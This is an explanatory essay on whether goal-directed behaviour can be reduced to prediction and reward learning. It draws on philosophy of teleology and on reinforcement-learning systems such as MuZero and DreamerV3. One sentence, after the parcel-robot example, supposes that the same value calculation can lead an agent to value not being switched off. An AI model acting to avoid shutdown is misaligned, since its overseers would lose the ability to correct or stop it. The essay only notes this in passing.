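# Can goal-directed behaviour be reduced to prediction of consequences and learning from reward?

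## What exactly would be reduced to what?

Goal-directed behaviour is behaviour aimed at an outcome, as when a person walks to a café to get coffee or a chess program gives up a rook to force checkmate. Philosophers have argued about it since antiquity, because the outcome that seems to explain the action has not happened yet when the action occurs, and sometimes never does. Reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies how an agent can learn by interaction to collect as much reward as possible, has supplied a candidate explanation. On this proposal, an agent needs only two things to aim at a future outcome: a learned model that predicts what each action leads to, and reward-driven updating that determines which of the predicted results it pursues.

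### The behaviour to be explained

A woman leaves her flat to buy a cup of coffee at the café on the corner. Roadworks block her street, so she goes round by the canal. The café is shut, so she tries the bakery opposite. Once she has her coffee, she stops looking. On another morning every place is shut and she arrives at work without coffee, even though she was trying to get some the whole time.

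So she persists, switches to new means when the old ones fail, stops when she has what she came for, and can fail. Dead matter behaves differently, as James showed with several examples in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). Iron filings fly towards a magnet, but if a card covers its poles, they press against the card for ever and never travel round the edge. Air bubbles rising in a pail of water lodge under an upturned jar, where a frog would search about until it dived back under the rim. Romeo, walled off from Juliet, can change his path to reach a fixed end, whereas the filings follow a fixed path and reach the magnet only by accident. James took the choice of means to a future end as his criterion of mind.

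James also reported cases that challenge the criterion. Frogs without cerebral hemispheres often found their way out from under the glass too. A headless frog with acid on its right knee will wipe it off with the right foot, and if the experimenter has amputated that foot, the frog will often use the left. Some of James's contemporaries concluded that the spinal cord has purposes. James declined to say whether they were right. The case is also awkward for the modern proposal, because its defenders must either find prediction and reward learning in a headless frog or deny that the wiping is goal-directed.

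Biologists now work with longer lists of features. *Mind Everywhere*, a framework for goal-directedness in biology, lists persistence, the ability to reach a goal from different starting points, and the ability to reach it by different means (an animal can cool itself by sweating, panting or sitting in the shade). It also includes learning, but as one feature among several, whereas the proposed reduction makes learning half of the explanation.

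A system can have a goal and fail to reach it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) summarises work by Everitt and colleagues (2025), who built a measure of goal-directedness that allows for what a system is able to do. In language models, the programs behind chatbots, this measure differed from plain performance. A weak system can use all of its ability to pursue a goal while a stronger one uses only part.

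### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

An agent's *state* is its situation at a given moment, such as being at the crossroads with her street closed, in the woman's case. An *action* is anything she can do there. Her *policy* is the rule, explicit or implicit, by which she picks an action in each situation. *Reward* is the number that a learning system receives and uses to adjust its values or its policy. The designer of a machine decides which outcomes produce reward, for example one point for a won game. Nobody assigns points to an animal, so its reward has to be generated internally. In *Reinforcement learning*, a guide to the field for philosophers of mind, the philosopher Haas assumes only that brains assign reward to sensory input without the person being aware of it, and leaves open how they do it.

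*Value* is the total future reward, discounted for delay, that the agent can expect from a state or an action. *Discounting* means counting a reward for less the longer it takes to arrive. Haas uses coffee to distinguish value from reward. Drinking it is rewarding and grinding the beans almost certainly isn't, but grinding has a high value because it leads to drinking. This is how an agent can take many unrewarding steps in a row and still be working toward a reward.

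A *world model* is anything that predicts which state follows from a given state and action. It may be a full map of the town or a rough expectation that the canal path comes out near the café. *Planning* is comparing the predicted outcomes of possible actions before acting. The theory expresses this comparison in equations. An agent that chooses by consulting its world model is *model-based*. A *model-free* agent uses stored values or habits instead. On an ordinary morning the woman may well be model-free, walking the usual way with her mind elsewhere, and consult her world model only when she meets the roadworks.

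These pieces give a first account of her morning. She persists because coffee keeps its high value at every step. When the street is closed, her world model predicts that the canal path also leads to the café, so that path gains the value the old one had. She fails when the model is wrong, or when nothing she can do leads to coffee. Stopping is harder to explain. A machine that earns a point for every cup has no reason to stop at one. The woman stops because a second cup is worth less to her after the first. To account for this, the description of her state has to include her body, and her reward has to depend on her body's state.

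### Two kinds of updating

People sometimes summarise the proposal as "reward-based model updating", which conflates two processes. *The role of reinforcement learning and value-based decision-making frameworks*, a review of research on eating, illustrates the difference with a morning trip to a coffee shop. If a customer gets a free doughnut with her coffee, she has a positive *reward prediction error*, a gap between the reward she expected and the reward she got. If she is given decaffeinated coffee by mistake, the error is negative. If she finds the shop closed for maintenance, she has made a *state prediction error*, because the world is in a different condition from the one she predicted.

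A learner uses state prediction errors to correct its world model, and reward prediction errors to correct its values or policy. It can correct values before the reward arrives. In Haas's example, a forecaster puts the chance of rain on Saturday at 90 per cent on Monday and at 60 per cent on Tuesday. The forecaster can then lower the Monday estimate without waiting for Saturday. *Temporal-difference learning*, a standard method in the field, adjusts values this way, moving each estimate towards the one that follows it.

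*States versus Rewards* (Gläscher, Daw and colleagues, 2010) reports an experiment that detected the correction of a world model with no reward present. Eighteen people in a brain scanner looked at abstract pictures and pressed a left or a right button. The first press led to one of two further pictures, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and a second press led to one of three final pictures. For the first 80 trials there were no rewards, and the screen showed the participants which button to press. During a break, the experimenters explained that the final pictures would now pay 0, 10 or 25 cents and let the participants practise that part. After the break, the participants chose which buttons to press.

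A purely model-free learner would have gained nothing from the first session, since it contained no reward and so no reward errors. On the very first free choice, however, 13 of the 18 participants picked the better button. With so few people, that result is only just statistically significant. Gläscher and colleagues found stronger evidence when they refitted their learning model 1,000 times with the first session's trials in shuffled order. Of the shuffled versions, 99.6 per cent explained people's later choices worse than the real order did. The participants had learned from the particular transitions they saw. In the scans, state errors correlated with activity in the intraparietal sulcus and the lateral prefrontal cortex, and reward errors with activity in the ventral striatum, deep in the brain. Over the whole second session, a mixture of model-based and model-free choice fitted behaviour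 better than either alone.

The anatomical division is less clean than that study suggests. Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, expected the ventral striatum to carry a purely model-free signal but found that it also reflected model-based predictions. In rats, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, found that the release of dopamine, a chemical long linked to errors about reward, also tracked errors about neutral cues that predicted nothing of value. The same chemical signal may therefore serve both kinds of learning.

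Even so, the two corrections do different work. When the woman finds the café shut, she learns something about the café. She wants coffee exactly as much as before. A world model could become perfect through state errors alone and still leave its owner with no reason to go anywhere. (Some model-based systems also store a forecast of how much reward each state brings. Correcting that forecast takes a reward error, wherever the engineer chooses to file it.)

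### Three claims

The proposal contains three claims, and its defenders and critics often argue about different ones. The *mechanism claim* is that an agent selects its goal-directed actions by predicting their outcomes and valuing those outcomes. The *origin claim* is that past updates driven by reward fixed what the agent values. The *identity claim* is that having a goal is nothing more than prediction plus reward-driven updating.

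Two programs that play noughts and crosses show that a system can fit the mechanism claim without fitting the origin claim, and vice versa. The forum post *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* discusses them before suggesting that goal-directed simply means model-based. One program works through the possible continuations and picks the move with the best guaranteed result. The other looks up its move in a table. They play identically. The searching program fits the mechanism claim, but it never learned from reward, because a programmer wrote in that winning is good. If the other program's table was filled in by trial and error, with a reward for each win, that program fits the origin claim even though it predicts nothing when it moves.

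Even if prediction selected the actions of every agent anyone has ever met, and reward fixed their values, the identity claim, that having a goal is the same thing as predicting consequences and learning from reward, could still be false. Every animal with a heart may also have kidneys, but having a heart is not the same thing as having kidneys. Whether the identity claim could be true while the other two claims are false depends on how it is read. On one reading, having a goal consists in possessing the machinery for prediction and reward learning. A newborn animal could have that machinery in working order but so far move towards warmth by reflex, and value warmth because evolution built it that way. On this reading the newborn has goals, although prediction did not select its movement and reward did not fix its values. A stricter reading ties a goal to the actual predictions and updates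 behind an action. The identity claim then implies the other two, so a counterexample to either would refute it.

Different evidence would count against each claim. For the mechanism claim, it would be an agent that clearly pursues a goal without predicting anything. A commenter under the forum post suggests a hard-coded maze solver that follows the wall on its right until it reaches the exit. It contains nothing that looks like a model, and the commenter considers it at least somewhat goal-directed. The example is only suggestive, because the solver would keep following the wall even if there were an open exit one step to its left. A better counterexample would be an animal that still found new means to its end after brain damage had destroyed its ability to predict their results. James's frogs are candidates, if nothing in the remaining nervous system makes predictions.

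The origin claim has difficulty explaining why agents value things that no reward taught them to value, as with inborn preferences. A defender can reply that natural selection did the updating, but selection works through which organisms leave offspring, and no organism receives that as a number during its life. Goals that people set for themselves may be a bigger problem. Haas reports a suggestion by Juechems and Summerfield (2019) that people adopt targets such as getting married or going to graduate school, and that the brain computes reward from the distance still to go. On this account, the reward depends on the goal. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) argues more broadly that in living agents the reward function, and even the way the agent divides the world into states, depends on what the agent is pursuing at the time. This argument is theoretical and does not settle the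 matter. If it is right, though, goals explain reward, which reverses the origin claim and makes the identity claim look circular.

A single clear case of a goal without the machinery, or of the machinery without a goal, would refute the identity claim. But it is hard to get people to agree that a case is clear. For example, the noughts-and-crosses program that searches ahead has never learned from reward, so someone committed to the identity claim will deny that it has the goal of winning, and it is hard to see what observation of the program would change that person's mind. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) points out that even a broken thermostat, stuck at 20 degrees, fits the description of a system whose goal is 20 degrees, so some further test has to rule out trivial cases. One such test, which goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is whether describing a system as having goals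 helps anyone predict or understand it.

### Explaining goals and explaining them away

A reduction here would show that the facts about goals hold because of facts about predictions, values and updates, without assuming a goal anywhere in the explanation. Goals would still exist after a successful reduction, just as water still exists now that chemists have found it is H2O. Explaining something away means concluding that it doesn't exist. People once attributed the movement of James's iron filings to a kind of love for the magnet, and they dropped that idea when physics explained the movement better.

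Philosophers of desire have tried the first route. Schroeder and Arpaly (2014), as Haas reports, hold that states of the brain's reward system are the essence of desire just as H2O is the essence of water. Their theory covers only what a person wants for its own sake, so it leaves out wanting to take the bus for the sake of the environment. On Haas's own broader account, to desire something is to attribute reward or expected value to it, knowingly or not, so wanting to grind the beans also counts. A theory of either kind must still explain what a desire is about. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) proposes separating the syntactic properties of a goal representation from its semantic ones, roughly its form from its meaning. A theory could get the form right without explaining why a stored number concerns coffee rather than, say, warmth.

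Haas also raises the more radical option of giving up the everyday notion of desire and using reward and expected value instead in debates about weakness of will or about blame in addiction. Whether that would explain desire or abolish it depends on how much of the everyday notion the new terms can express. We can test this with the woman who reached her desk without coffee. She failed at something that morning, while a colleague who also arrived without coffee but never wanted any did not. If the technical terms can express that difference, they explain her goal, but if they can describe only a wrong prediction and a lower reward than expected, they abolish it, just as the filings' love was abolished.

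## How can an outcome that has not happened yet explain an action?

If asked why she is there, the woman on the canal path will say, "To get coffee." Her answer explains her walk by something that will happen ten minutes later, if it happens at all. Causes come before their effects, so getting coffee cannot have caused the walk, and on the morning when every shop is shut, she gets no coffee. Philosophers call explanations like hers *teleological*, from the Greek *telos*, an end or goal. According to *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* (1990), Christian Wolff coined the word "teleology" in 1728 for the part of natural philosophy that explains the purposes of things. By the twentieth century many scientists distrusted the idea. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) attributed this distrust to earlier definitions of teleology, which required a cause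 to come later than its effect.

Tugby, in *Teleology*, answers the worry with the example of a knife. Its function is to cut even if it is never used, and in that case there is no future cutting to cause anything in the present. So a statement about what the knife is for must be at least partly about the knife as it is now. The same should hold for the woman. Some fact that already holds must make it true that she is after coffee and not just taking a walk. Philosophers and scientists have looked for that fact in how her behaviour corrects itself, inside her head, in her past and in her surroundings.

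### Steering by error

Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the 1943 paper to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that would forecast where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. One of the paper's examples of a purposeful machine is a torpedo that steers towards the sound of a ship, turning its rudder to reduce the error in its course. Engineers call this *negative feedback*, in which signals from the goal hold back movements that would otherwise overshoot it. Each turn of the rudder is caused by an error that existed a moment earlier. The explosion has not happened yet, but the ship is already there, making the sound that guides the torpedo.

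In this scheme, behaviour could be purposeful without prediction. An amoeba follows the source it reacts to, whereas a cat chasing a mouse runs to where the mouse is going to be, and someone throwing a stone at a moving target has to foresee the paths of both the target and the stone. Rosenblueth and his co-authors counted all three as purposeful. The amoeba, which does not predict, is therefore as much a problem for the mechanism claim as James's headless frog.

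The scheme allows for some failures. A machine that overshoots and then overcorrects will swing more and more widely until it misses, and Rosenblueth and colleagues saw the same pattern in patients with damage to the cerebellum, whose hands shake harder as they bring a glass of water to their lips. In both cases the target exists, but the philosopher Richard Taylor objected in 1950 that people also search for things that don't exist. An alchemist may spend his life looking for the philosopher's stone, with no signal from the stone to correct his course. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) gives the example of a salmon swimming home to a stream that has dried up. Taylor also thought the 1943 definition was too broad, because it required a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation to some other object or event, and nearly everything that moves eventually does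 that.

Braithwaite, Sommerhoff and Nagel tried to describe the pattern of purposeful behaviour more exactly. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, sets out the two properties they relied on. A system is *plastic* if it reaches an outcome from different starting points or by different routes, and *persistent* if it compensates for disturbances that would otherwise have kept it from the outcome. A falcon hunting in a field has both properties, but so does a marble in a bowl, which settles at the bottom wherever on the side it is released and rolls back if pushed. Nagel, following Sommerhoff, therefore added a condition he called orthogonality, roughly that the disturbance and the correction must be able to vary independently. The marble fails this condition because its distance from the bottom fixes the force that pulls it back. Nagel's own example, the regulation of water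 in the blood, meets it because when someone drinks a lot, healthy kidneys remove the excess but diseased ones may not.

That may deal with the marble, but it doesn't deal with the salmon. If having a goal means reaching it reliably, a system that never gets there seems to have no goal. Israel Scheffler illustrated the difficulty with a cat crouching at a mousehole from which nothing emerges. The cat would have caught a mouse if one had come out, but this can't be what makes its goal a mouse rather than something else. As Scheffler pointed out, the cat would also have gone for a bowl of cream, and it is not waiting for cream. Tugby adds a case in which the cat is waiting for a mouse but would have let it go if one had appeared, because its owner would have offered it some salmon at that very moment.

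Defenders can add "provided nothing gets in the way", but then they have to say what counts as getting in the way. Nobody can list every possible obstacle. And if an obstacle is simply whatever stops the cat from catching the mouse, the claim becomes that the cat would catch the mouse unless something stopped it, which is true of any cat and any mouse. Tugby does not claim to have proved that no better formula exists, but he prefers to treat what the cat would do as a symptom of its goal, and the goal as a real property of the cat that cannot be reduced to anything without a purpose. The prediction account offers another candidate for what causes the symptoms.

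### A state inside the agent

If the cat's goal consists partly in a brain state that represents a caught mouse, that state can cause the cat to crouch at an empty hole, because it exists before the crouching and whether or not there is a mouse. In the same way, a brain state that represents the philosopher's stone can cause the alchemist to search for it, even though the stone doesn't exist.

In *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation*, Perry proposed in 1917 that an action is purposive when its agreement with the agent's expectation determines it. Malcolm's *The Conceivability of Mechanism* gave the general form of explanations by goals and beliefs: whenever an organism has a goal and believes that some behaviour is required to bring it about, it will behave that way. In the 1970s, Andrew Woodfield made wanting the core of goal-directedness and extended the concept to processes that arise from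 an inner state sufficiently like wanting. The mechanism claim descends from these views. It replaces the woman's belief that the canal path leads to the café with a world model, and her wish with the value attached to the predicted coffee.

Malcolm thought that his general statement, unlike the laws of neurophysiology, was not a contingent law. It does sound more like part of what "goal" means. If someone says that she wants coffee above all else, knows where to get it and stays in her chair for no reason, we doubt that she wants it. This is a problem for anyone who treats the want as a separate cause of the behaviour. Defenders of the prediction account have a decent reply, at least for machines. An engineer can change a program's stored values, leave its world model alone and see whether it acts differently.

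Nagel also objected that a tadpole's growth into a frog is plainly goal-directed, yet he could find nothing in its genes that resembles a desire or a belief. Okasha agrees about the tadpole but still regards inner representation as the most promising basis for a general account. The representation need not be conscious. A system could have an inner state that represents the goal, compare that state with its present condition, and act to reduce the difference. It is much more doubtful that genes represent the finished frog in this sense.

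The tadpole hardly matters for the mechanism claim, since growing legs is not an action. But if we leave it out, "goal-directed" may no longer refer to a single kind of thing in nature. Okasha takes seriously the possibility that it never did, and that we group tadpoles with migrating birds because both remind us of people trying to do something. Such resemblance can mislead. Portia spiders, for example, seem to study the terrain before taking a detour to their prey, losing sight of the prey on the way. According to the experiments Okasha cites, they do not plan, but use a simple rule that depends on whether they see horizontal lines. If so, they do not select their movements by predicting outcomes, even though their hunting looks plastic and persistent.

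Anyone who relies on inner representation faces a harder question about what makes a state of the cat's brain stand for a mouse. The answer cannot be a mouse behind the hole, because there isn't one. Many philosophers have looked to the past for an answer.

### What happened before

In the early 1970s, the philosopher Larry Wright argued that behaviour aims at a goal when it tends to bring the goal about and occurs *because* it tends to do so. For example, a rat presses a lever for food because pressing has tended to produce food. The food that explains the press is food the rat has already eaten, so the rat is still pressing for food even if the experimenter has just emptied the dispenser.

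A behaviour's goal can differ from its benefit. Wright gave the example of plankton that move up and down in the water each day. He wrote that experiments with artificial light show their goal is a constant level of light, whereas the function of the movement is to keep their oxygen supply steady. Okasha corrects the biology, since the movement more likely helps them avoid predators, but accepts that goal and benefit can differ. This matters for the origin claim because a learner rewarded for one thing may come to pursue another that merely accompanied it.

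Wright analysed functions in much the same way, holding that a thing's function is the effect that explains why the thing is there. Christopher Boorse replied with counterexamples. A hornet buzzing in a woodshed frightens the farmer who would otherwise go in and kill it. The buzzing continues because it frightens him, but frightening him is not its function. Similarly, a man may be too fat to exercise and stay fat because he doesn't exercise, but preventing exercise is not the function of his fat.

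Ruth Millikan's theory of selected functions, published in the 1980s, excludes such cases by requiring a history of copying. Roughly, a heart has the function of pumping because pumping by earlier hearts helped produce more hearts. The case of one frightened farmer involves no such history. Learning from reward resembles selection within a single lifetime, since rewarded actions become more frequent. Fred Dretske, and later Patrick Butlin in the Croatian Journal of Philosophy (2022), considered agency in systems that learn.

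Suppose stray molecules came together by chance into an exact double of the woman on the canal path. The double would walk to the café, find it shut and try the bakery, but on Millikan's theory it would have no purposes, because nothing in its past selected them. Millikan accepted this consequence, which many philosophers find incredible. Defenders answer that biology studies creatures with ancestors, and that our intuitions about a fantastic coincidence should not decide what purposes are. Tugby notes that those who rely on plasticity and persistence can disagree with Millikan, since a system formed by accident may still be goal-directed if it has the right organisation. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama also look to present organisation, but they want to keep a standard for mistakes. They discuss infants who watch someone hide a toy in a new place and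 then search in the old one. They explain the error as a failure of coordination among the infant's current habits and goals, so they don't need to appeal to evolution.

The double also poses a problem for explanations that appeal to inner representation. If brain states get their meaning from their history, then nothing in the double's head is about cafés, and its world model predicts nothing, even though it is physically identical to the woman's. A defender of the mechanism claim who wants the double to have goals will need an account of meaning that does not depend on history.

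### Guidance from outside

*Upper-directed systems* (McShea, 2012) began a line of work that locates the source of direction outside the agent. *An externalist teleology* (Babcock and McShea, 2021) explains persistence and plasticity by a *field*, meaning any larger physical structure that surrounds the thing it directs. The torpedo moves through a field of sound that spreads from the ship, and it can pick up the direction from any starting point in that field and again after a current drags it away. Young sunflowers follow the sun across the sky, but they stop their daily swing in a greenhouse with a fixed lamp. The plant's genes and tissues bend it but contain no information about where the light is. Babcock and McShea call this internal part "mechanism" and reserve "guidance" for what comes from outside. Babcock and McShea (2023) therefore recommend including fields alongside mechanisms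 in an explanation.

This account is persuasive for a bacterium following a trail of chemicals to its food, and it gives some reason to doubt that every pursuit of a goal rests on prediction. But its definition of a field is so broad that it also covers a marble in a bowl, since the marble is a small thing inside a larger one that directs it. The marble hardly wanders, though, so it may not count as goal-directed under *Freedom and purpose in biology* (McShea, 2016), which holds that goal-directed things are partly free to wander and partly directed by a field, with the two in balance.

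The alchemist's search is harder to explain with fields, because no field can spread from a stone that doesn't exist. Babcock and McShea suggest that an intention is itself a field. Someone who means to buy bread may think about her car keys and the traffic, or take a call from a friend, but the intention keeps drawing her thoughts back to bread. The intention is inside her but outside those thoughts, and larger fields guide it in turn. In *Recent Research*, McShea calls this application to human wants speculative. Even if it is right, the alchemist keeps searching because of a state within him that concerns the stone, which is very close to what Woodfield believed.

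Appealing to fields also leaves open what would count as a mistake. *Living systems are targeted* (2025), a critique of the theory, classes it among views that explain the goals of living things by phenomena that involve no norms. A moth that circles a light bulb all night is following the field of light as its nervous system makes it do. Most people would say that something has gone wrong for the moth, but the field of light alone doesn't explain what.

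### Goals that nobody reaches

The mechanism claim requires the inner representation. To choose between the canal path and another way round the roadworks, the woman must already have an inner representation of where each route leads, and she can't get it from signals while the café is out of sight. The origin claim depends on history, but less strongly than Millikan's view does. Even if reward fixed the values of every agent that has ever lived, that would not settle whether a chance double has goals. Only the strict form of the identity claim, which ties each goal to actual past updates, implies that the double is not trying to get coffee.

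History by itself explains why the rat presses at the empty dispenser, because earlier presses worked, but it does not explain the alchemist's search, since no one's efforts have ever tended to produce the philosopher's stone. We could treat his search as an instance of a broader kind of behaviour that has often succeeded, doing what one believes will bring about what one wants, but that brings belief back into the explanation.

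A defender of the proposal can combine prediction with past reward. Gold has rewarded the alchemist in the past, and his world model falsely predicts that the stone would make gold, so the stone takes on some of gold's value. He can therefore pursue it all his life even though no one has ever found it. This explanation works as long as he wants the stone for what it would bring him. If he wants it for its own sake, his world model has no further payoff to predict, and past reward alone has to explain how he came to value something that has never rewarded anyone. If his teachers praised him for his devotion to the stone, the praise was the reward, and the defender still has to explain why he came to want the stone itself.

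## How are actions and subgoals chosen by predicting consequences?

The alchemist values the stone because he expects it to make gold. The theory of planning has an exact rule for how value passes back from an outcome to the steps that lead to it. In an invented example, a robot at a loading bay has a parcel to deliver to a flat. It earns 10 points for a delivery and nothing for anything else. It gets in one time in five if it goes straight to the door, and nine times in ten if it first takes a key from a hook, which adds one step. It has one try at the door each day.

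A planning robot has learned from earlier days how often each action led to each result, and these frequencies are its world model. Before moving, it uses the model to predict the results of candidate sequences of actions, which engineers call *rolling out* the sequences. It scores the predicted results, carries out the first action of the best sequence, observes the result and then plans again. If it finds the hook empty, it corrects its model before replanning.

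### How the key gets its value

The rule for scoring is the *Bellman equation*, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

$$V(s)=\max_{a}\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\big]$$

Here $V(s)$ is the value of the present state $s$, and $a$ is an action the agent could take in it. $P(s'\mid s,a)$ is the world model's probability that $s'$ will be the next state. $R(s,a,s')$ is the reward for that step, and $\gamma$ is the discount per step, between 0 and 1. The sum weights each possible next state by its probability, and "max" picks the action with the highest total. $V$ appears on both sides of the equation, so the value of a state depends on the values of the states after it.

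The values are easiest to calculate backwards from the delivery. Once the robot holds the key, trying the door is worth 9, which is the 0.9 probability of success times the reward of 10. Fetching the key earns nothing itself, but it leads to that state one step later, so it is worth 9 times the discount of 0.9, or 8.1. Going straight to the door is worth only 0.2 × 10 = 2, so the robot goes for the key.

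The agent was never rewarded for holding a key. Getting the key became a subgoal because of what the model predicts about doors. It would stop being a subgoal if the door were unlocked more than 81 per cent of the time, because going straight to the door would then be worth more than 8.1. The same calculation can give value to keeping the battery charged or to not being switched off.

A model-free robot can reach the same behaviour without predicting anything. It stores a number $Q(s,a)$ for each action in each state and adjusts it after every step it takes:

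$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\big[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\big]$$

The arrow means "replace with". The robot has just done $a$ in state $s$, received the reward $r$ and arrived in $s'$, where its best stored value for any next action $a'$ is $\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$. The bracket is the reward prediction error, and the learning rate $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the fraction of that error the robot corrects in each update. The formula contains no probabilities because the robot uses the next state it actually reached. After enough deliveries, the stored values settle near 9, 8.1 and 2, and the two robots' behaviour looks the same.

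Suppose the customer no longer wants parcels, and the operator sets the reward for a delivery to 0. The planner recalculates with the new reward, gets 0 for every route and leaves the key on its hook. The model-free robot still fetches the key because its stored value for doing so is 8.1. On the first day this value does not change, because taking the key still leads to a state with a stored value of 9. The error occurs only at the door, where a learning rate of 0.5 reduces the stored value from 9 to 4.5. Over the next four days, the value of fetching the key drops to about 6.1, 4.1, 2.5 and 1.5. On the sixth day the robot ignores the key and goes straight to the door, because the value of 2 it stored for that action has never been corrected. Psychologists use outcome devaluation to look for the same difference in animals.

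The planner adapts quickly only because the operator enters the new reward directly. If it had to learn from experience what deliveries are worth, it would also need to make at least one worthless delivery first.

### Where the goal enters in working systems

Richard Sutton's Dyna architecture, from around 1990, combined the two methods. After each real step, a Dyna agent adjusts its stored action values and records the next state and reward. Between real steps, it adjusts the values again, using these records as imagined experience. With Dyna, the parcel robot could learn from a single worthless delivery, because imagined trips overnight would pass the value of 0 back from the door to the key. Dyna predicts the next state and the reward, and the rewards it has recorded define its goal.

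*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned these games without access to their rules. MuZero's model predicts the next reward, the value of the position and the move that a search would recommend, rather than the next board or screen. Its internal states need not resemble anything in the game. Observed rewards define the goal, and in board games they are 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The program simulated 800 continuations before each move in a board game. It matched the performance of AlphaZero, a predecessor that had the rules.

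To see what the model contributed, Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced MuZero's training method with a model-free one and removed the search. This version learned the video game Ms. Pac-Man more slowly and levelled off at a much lower score. But the full MuZero also played the Atari games well when it took moves directly from its learned policy with hardly any search, because by the end of training the policy had learned much of what the search used to find.

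MuZero also shows that prediction cannot always be separated from value. Its model keeps whatever helps to predict reward, value and good moves, and may discard other information. A model trained to win at Go might be useless for making attractive patterns with the stones, even though the rules for placing them are the same.

DreamerV3 goes further in turning predictions into a stored policy. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023; published in *Nature* in 2025) describes a world model that predicts a compressed code of what the agent will sense next, along with the reward and whether the episode will continue. An actor network chooses actions and a critic network estimates value. Both are trained on imagined sequences 16 steps long, and the critic's estimate covers rewards beyond the sixteenth step. The discount factor is 0.997 per step,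 so a reward 1,000 steps away still counts for about 5 per cent of its full value. With one set of settings, DreamerV3 learned more than 150 tasks, and it was the first program to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft from scratch without human examples.

When it plays, however, DreamerV3 takes its next action directly from the actor, without looking ahead. Read strictly, the mechanism claim is therefore false of its actions, because the policy selects them and prediction was used only to train that policy. If the designers changed the reward, the agent would need new experience to correct its reward predictor and then more imagined practice to correct the actor. Until then, it could keep fetching the key even if it had an excellent world model.

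Many planners in 2026 use an image as the goal. *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) describes a typical procedure. An encoder turns the current camera image and the goal image into lists of numbers, with 1,280 numbers for each of 256 patches. The planner generates many sequences of actions, and the world model predicts the list of numbers at the end of each one. Each sequence is scored by the average squared difference between its predicted list and the goal's list. The planner keeps the best sequences, generates new ones similar to those and repeats, a procedure called the *cross-entropy method*. The robot then executes the first action, observes and plans again. The planner in *Supervise What Decides Success* (2026) is similar and also ranks candidates by this distance alone.

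The goal is therefore used only in the final comparison, so swapping the goal picture changes the behaviour without changing the world model. In several of these systems, neither the world model nor the planner was trained on reward for any task. Like the noughts-and-crosses program that searches ahead, these systems fit the mechanism claim but not the origin claim.

*Self-Adapting Goals Allow Transfer of Predictive Models to New Tasks* (Ellefsen and Torresen, 2019) tested whether an agent could adapt to a new task by changing only its goals. In a shooting game, the agent used an already trained network to predict how each action would affect its ammunition, health and number of kills. Three weights set how much each of these mattered, and the standard weights favoured attack. In a harder version of the game, where the agent began with 10 per cent health and no ammunition, it often died using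 those weights. Ellefsen and Torresen then evolved a small network to adjust the weights during play, leaving the predictor unchanged. The agent did significantly better, concentrating on ammunition until it had some and then switching to attack. The evolution took 5,000 one-minute games, compared with about 95,000 for training the original agent. Here the subgoal of getting ammunition came from changing the weights, whereas the parcel robot's key gets its value from the predictions.

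*BeJEPA* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives reward from the goal, much as Juechems and Summerfield suggested people do. The system controls a humanoid robot, and its target combines a posture, a position and a heading. At every moment, the reward is the similarity between the encoded target and the encoded present state, and the system uses this reward to learn its policy. One predictor forecasts the immediate effect of an action, whatever the goal. Another forecasts the states the robot will pass through afterwards while it pursues this particular target, and a version of the Bellman equation links the two predictors. A robot that already holds the right posture a metre from the right spot has to give up that posture for a while to step there. The forecast of later states lets the system value the step even though it makes the present match worse.

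### When exact predictions are not enough

A planner without such a long-range forecast can get stuck, like James's iron filings against the card. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Aim Short to Reach Far*, proved that this can happen even if every prediction is exact. In their example, a point must travel along the U-shaped curve y = x² from (−1, 1) on the left arm to a goal at (2, 4) on the right arm. The squared straight-line distance to the goal is 18 at the start and 20 at the bottom of the curve. The planner looks only five actions ahead, too few to get past the bottom, so every move it considers ends farther from the goal than staying put, and it never moves. Searching through more five-action plans wouldn't help, because staying put already has the best score.

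Planning with the Bellman equation avoids this trap because it scores the hook by what can follow from reaching it. The parcel robot would go to the hook even if it were in the opposite direction from the door. So the "valuing" in the mechanism claim has to cover more than how closely an outcome resembles the goal. A planner that predicts only a few steps ahead also needs some way to account for what happens after them. MuZero and DreamerV3 use learned values for this. Such a planner could also aim for a nearer goal.

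Liu and colleagues tested planning towards a nearer target on four simulated tasks, with 128 pairs of start and goal for each. Their method searches recorded routes for a stretch that begins like the present image and ends like the goal, then uses an image from just after the start of that stretch as a temporary target. With the same world model and the same search, this raised average success from 9.2 to 59.8 per cent. On every task, two rounds of search towards the temporary target did better than thirty towards the final goal. In the block-pushing task, 100 of the 125 failures with the final goal were stalls, and all 89 successes with the temporary target involved a detour. The method had the advantage of recordings of the same tasks and information about how many actions separated each start from its goal.

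*Latent Geometry Beyond Search* (2026) reports a related problem with choosing actions without search. A network learned to infer, almost perfectly, which action leads from one state to the next. But it performed poorly when it had to follow a straight line in the encoded space from a start to a distant goal, because the line didn't give it a route that the robot could take.

A planner can also generate its own subgoals. In *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), one world model predicts the results of single movements and another predicts the results of whole chunks of movement. A high-level planner uses the second model to find a coarse route to the goal image. The first state predicted on that route becomes the target for a low-level planner, which works out the movements. Both planners plan again as new images arrive. The models learned from about 130 hours of robot recordings,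 without rewards for particular tasks.

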